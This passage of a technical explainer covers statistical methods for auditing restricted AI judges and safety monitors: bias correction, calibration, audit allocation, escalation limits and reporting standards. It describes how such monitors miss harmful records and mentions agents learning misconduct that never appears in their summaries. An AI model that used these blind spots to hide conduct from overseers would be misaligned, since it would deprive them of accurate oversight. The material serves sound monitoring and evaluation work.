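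A poor judge can make the corrected estimate less precise than the audit alone. For rare events, this happens roughly when a judge's false flags outnumber its true ones. If the judge in the example had 40 false flags in the audit instead of 3, the standard error would be 0.70 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the restricted verdicts a weight, λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar T_{\text{audit}} + \lambda\,(\bar S_{\text{all}} - \bar S_{\text{audit}})$$

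Setting λ to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 uses the audit alone. For the judge with 40 false flags, the best λ is about 0.28, which lowers the standard error to 0.46 points.

### A separate correction for each system

An overseer comparing two systems may pool their audits to save money and apply one correction to both. In the earlier example of systems A and B, the caption judge gave both a score of 80%, but their true pass rates were 78% and 66%. With equal numbers of audited cases from each, the pooled correction is −8 points. Both corrected scores are then 72%, which still doesn't show the 12-point gap between the systems.

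Mozer shows that the bias from a pooled correction equals the difference between the judge's average errors on the two systems. Auditing more cases doesn't reduce this bias, but correcting each system using its own audit removes it.

Fiedler shows with real models that a shared correction can make a judge's comparison worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw scores from an AI judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. Correcting each model separately with PPI++ put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. The judge was barely better than chance at grading Gemma's answers, and Fiedler advises seriously doubting any estimate from a judge that poor.

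### Calibrating cheap scores

Many judges give a score instead of a flag, and a cheap judge's 80 may not correspond to a trusted judge's 80. Causal Judge Evaluation (Landesberg and Narayan, December 2025) learns the conversion from a small set of responses that have both scores. It fits a non-decreasing curve that gives the average trusted score for each cheap score. Another version also uses response length, to correct for judges that favour long answers. The method applies the curve to every response, then adds the average remaining error on the labelled ones, as the difference estimator does. A curve fitted to a few labels is uncertain, so the method refits it on many resampled versions of the data to calculate a confidence interval.

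Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Five systems answered each prompt, including one instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided the trusted scores. For the other four systems, 95% confidence intervals based on the raw cheap scores never contained the trusted average. After calibration, about 95% of the intervals did.

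Calibration improved rankings less, because the raw scores already ordered 91% of pairs of systems correctly. Calibrated scores averaged 94% across all test conditions. They reached 99% with the full set of prompts and trusted labels for 5% of the responses, at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

This is good evidence that a few labels can correct a weak judge, but it's less informative about a restricted one. GPT-4.1 nano read the same complete responses as GPT-5, so the test did not include errors from missing evidence. Also, the trusted scores came from a model, not from people.

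A calibration curve learned from an ordinary system's responses overstated the unhelpful system's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, although that system still ranked last. Calibration also failed when GPT-4o-mini judged its own code. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking each new system with 50 to 200 trusted labels to see whether the average error is still close to zero. This check detected both failures.

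A check of 200 records would usually miss an error like the one in the misconduct example, because the 0.7-point correction would have a standard error of 0.8 points. An average can also hide errors that cancel, such as 10 misses and 10 false flags. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the average error separately in ten bands of the score, which would reveal some of these cases. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes another calibration method but cautions that the method may not protect groups missing from the calibration data.

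The mix of labelled cases also affects the estimates. In a separate test on pairs of answers, human voters preferred answer A about half the time. Landesberg and Narayan's estimates were 0.14 too low when A won only 30% of the time in their calibration set, and 0.14 too high when it won 70%. Lee and colleagues' correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, stayed almost unbiased, but it was less precise when the calibration and test sets matched. An overseer who fills a calibration set with suspected misconduct should therefore use that correction or weight the cases back to their natural proportions.

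### Why the audit must include passes

An audit of only the flagged cases can't find the judge's misses, though an overseer with limited time may choose it because flags lead to action. In the example, this audit would show that 16 of 19 flags were right but would find none of the 10 misses. Anthropic's staff review of summaries had this weakness.

As Mozer explains, the overseer should audit more cases where the judge's errors vary most. Under a rule from survey statistics, the best share of the audit for each group of cases is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the errors in it. With the error rates from the example, about 93% of the audit should go to passes, because there are 98,000 of them. This lowers the standard error only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.33 points.

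A judge that also gives a suspicion score can help more. Suppose 8 of the 10 misses come from the most suspicious tenth of the passes. The best division of the audit is then about 10% flagged records, 35% suspicious passes and 55% remaining passes, which gives a standard error of 0.24 points. The overseer has to weight each group's average error by the group's share of all records.

### Escalating uncertain cases

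*Escalation* sends cases to a full-access judge when the restricted judge is unsure of its verdict. It is a sensible way to improve individual verdicts, but it can't replace a random audit.

In the example, the audit suggests that the restricted judge missed about 1,000 of the 100,000 records. Suppose the overseer escalates the 5,000 passes with the lowest confidence and finds 400 of the misses. The other 600 are among the 93,000 confident passes that nobody opens. The overseer's log would list 400 errors, all corrected, and none of the remaining 600.

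A restricted judge is likely to make many confident errors, such as judging the voice assistant's harmful conversations harmless because their transcripts looked that way. An overseer should therefore escalate uncertain cases and also audit a random sample of the confident ones.

### How many harmful cases an audit needs

The audit in the example gives a fairly good estimate of the overall rate of misconduct but an imprecise one of the judge's sensitivity. The restricted judge missed 10 of 26 harmful records, or 38%, but the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The range is wide because the estimate depends only on the 26 harmful records, not on the 974 harmless ones.

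Finding no misses at all can also be weak evidence. If the judge's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all of k randomly chosen harmful cases is (1 − m)ᵏ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{3}{k}$$

| Harmful cases audited, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate | Random audits needed if 2.7% of cases are harmful | Random audits needed if 0.1% are harmful |
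|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | about 1,850 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 3,700 | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 11,100 | 300,000 |

For very rare harms, a random audit large enough to measure sensitivity is impractical. The overseer can instead stage harmful cases, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many the judge catches. This measures sensitivity only to the kinds of harm someone thought to stage, and staged harm may be more obvious than real harm. A small random audit is still necessary because it can find kinds of harm nobody expected.

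### What an overseer stops seeing after deployment

Once people act on a restricted verdict, they often stop collecting the evidence that could show it was wrong. Schultzberg describes this for product updates. Before developers adopt a rule for shipping updates based on test scores, they have a test score and a measured effect on users for every past update. Afterwards, they ship high-scoring updates and drop low-scoring ones without an experiment, so they measure effects on users only for updates with middling scores. If high scores stop leading to real improvements, the remaining experiments may not reveal it.

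The same thing can happen with single verdicts. Suppose agents learn a new kind of misconduct that never appears in their summaries, and the number of missed records rises from 1,000 to 2,000 a month. The restricted judge still flags 2,000 records a month and reviewers still confirm about 84% of those flags, so nothing the overseer routinely looks at changes.

Schultzberg's remedy is to test a random share of the updates that the rule would have shipped in an experiment, and if necessary a share of those it would have dropped. The equivalent for single verdicts is to regularly audit a random sample of passes. If the overseer audits 500 passes a month, the doubling raises the expected number of misses from about 5 to about 10. The overseer would detect this only a little more than half the time from one month's results, but more than 90% of the time from three months' results. Detecting it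 sooner requires auditing more passes each month.

Schultzberg leaves the best audit rate as an open problem. Under Schultzberg's statistical model, the updates that still go through an experiment are enough to estimate how scores relate to effects on users. But only audits can test whether that relationship holds for updates that developers ship without an experiment.

### When to validate again

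An audit measures the error rates of one judge reading one kind of representation to answer one question about one system. If any of these changes, those rates may no longer apply, though the overseer can often reuse part of the earlier work.

| What changed | What the overseer can reuse | What the overseer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The restricted judge | Audited cases and their full-access verdicts | Run the new judge on the same cases |
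| The converter | Stored originals and their full-access verdicts | Convert the originals again and rerun the judge |
| The question | Stored originals | Get new full-access verdicts |
| The judged system or its training method | The audit procedure | Collect new cases and new full-access verdicts |

A new training method warrants a new audit even if the model's design stays the same, especially if developers rewarded the model for the restricted judge's approval.

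Mozer points out that companies often update their language models without notice. If one version of a judge scored the audit sample and a later version scored the other cases, the correction may be wrong. The overseer can record the model version with each verdict and rerun the judge on the same few hundred cases every week to see whether its verdicts change more than its usual randomness would explain.

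If an overseer tries 20 judges on the same 1,000 audited records and picks the one with the fewest errors, that judge's error rate on those records will probably be lower than its true error rate. The overseer should check the chosen judge on new cases.

### What to report

Medical researchers have had trouble getting trial reports to include even basic facts about their surrogates. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite a review of trials published in 2005 and 2006. Only 37 of the 109 reports with a surrogate as the main outcome discussed whether the surrogate was valid. In another review, only 27% of cardiovascular trials that relied on a surrogate had a later trial to verify the result.

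CONSORT-Surrogate is an 11-item checklist for reports of such trials, and its companion, SPIRIT-Surrogate, covers the plans researchers write beforehand. Most items have a direct equivalent for a restricted judge.

| What the trial report should state | Equivalent for a restricted judge |
|---|---|
| In the abstract, that the main outcome is a surrogate, and for what | In the summary of results, that the judge saw only captions, for example, and which full-access verdict they replace |
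| Why the investigators used a surrogate | Whether the reason was cost, length, privacy or a judge that reads only text |
| Evidence that the surrogate is valid, and valid in this setting | Error rates and past comparisons with full access, and the systems, converter and question they cover |
| Whether the sample size was based on an effect large enough to predict a real benefit | Whether the test can detect a gain above the surrogate threshold effect |
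| Results for each part of a combined outcome | Separate results for restricted and full-access verdicts if the score mixes them |
| Whether the trial could detect harms | The number of harmful cases audited and the highest plausible miss rate |
| Plans to verify the result on the true endpoint | The date and size of the next audit, and the result that would reverse the decision |
| Access to data on both endpoints | Whether others can analyse the paired verdicts |

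The checklist also covers whether investigators told participants, before they enrolled, that the trial would measure a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues could not find a trial report that did this well, so they adapted a passage from a published trial protocol as an example. For an AI system, the people to inform are those who rely on its safety results.

An evaluation plan should also list the other representations the evaluator considered. Otherwise, an evaluator could try captions, transcripts and summaries and report only the most flattering result. Fiedler adds that evaluators should state whether their scores are raw or corrected, and whether each system had its own correction. If the judge's error rates look bad, the evaluator should weaken the claim instead of looking for an estimator that gives a more favorable result.

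Manyara and colleagues also encourage investigators to record the true endpoint whenever they can, even if the trial is too small for firm conclusions about it. In the BELLINI trial, the drug venetoclax delayed the progression of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, but more of the patients who took it died. Because the investigators were also recording survival, they caught this and ended the trial early. A small full-access audit can give an overseer a similar warning.

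### When full access is wrong or unavailable

The difference estimator recovers the rate that full-access judges would have found, so it includes their mistakes. These mistakes matter most when harm is rare. If full-access judges catch every harmful record but wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones, they would report a true rate of 1.7% as 2.7%. The standard error of 0.36 points does not include this error, and a larger audit would not reduce it.

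A second reviewer can help, but should read a random sample of the cases where the restricted and full-access verdicts agree, as well as the cases where they differ. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss every mistake the two judges share.

Some material has no dependable full-access judge. Landesberg and Narayan assume that the trusted labels reflect what people care about, and treat choosing who supplies them as a governance question. When a record is too long for anyone to judge reliably, as with the 100-hour video collections in *PlaylistEval*, an overseer may have to build test cases whose answers are already known.

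Privacy rules may prevent an outside auditor from opening any originals, but the correction doesn't require the auditor to see them. A hospital could have its own staff review 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and release only the numbers of misses and false flags. The auditor would have to trust the staff's judgment and check that the hospital chose the conversations at random.

The auditor could also ask users for permission, but those who agree may have different conversations from those who refuse. If 60% agree, the audit provides no direct evidence about the other 40%, however many conversations it includes. The auditor can compare how often the restricted judge flags conversations in each group. A large difference would be a warning that the groups differ, but similar rates would not prove that the judge misses harmful conversations equally often in both.
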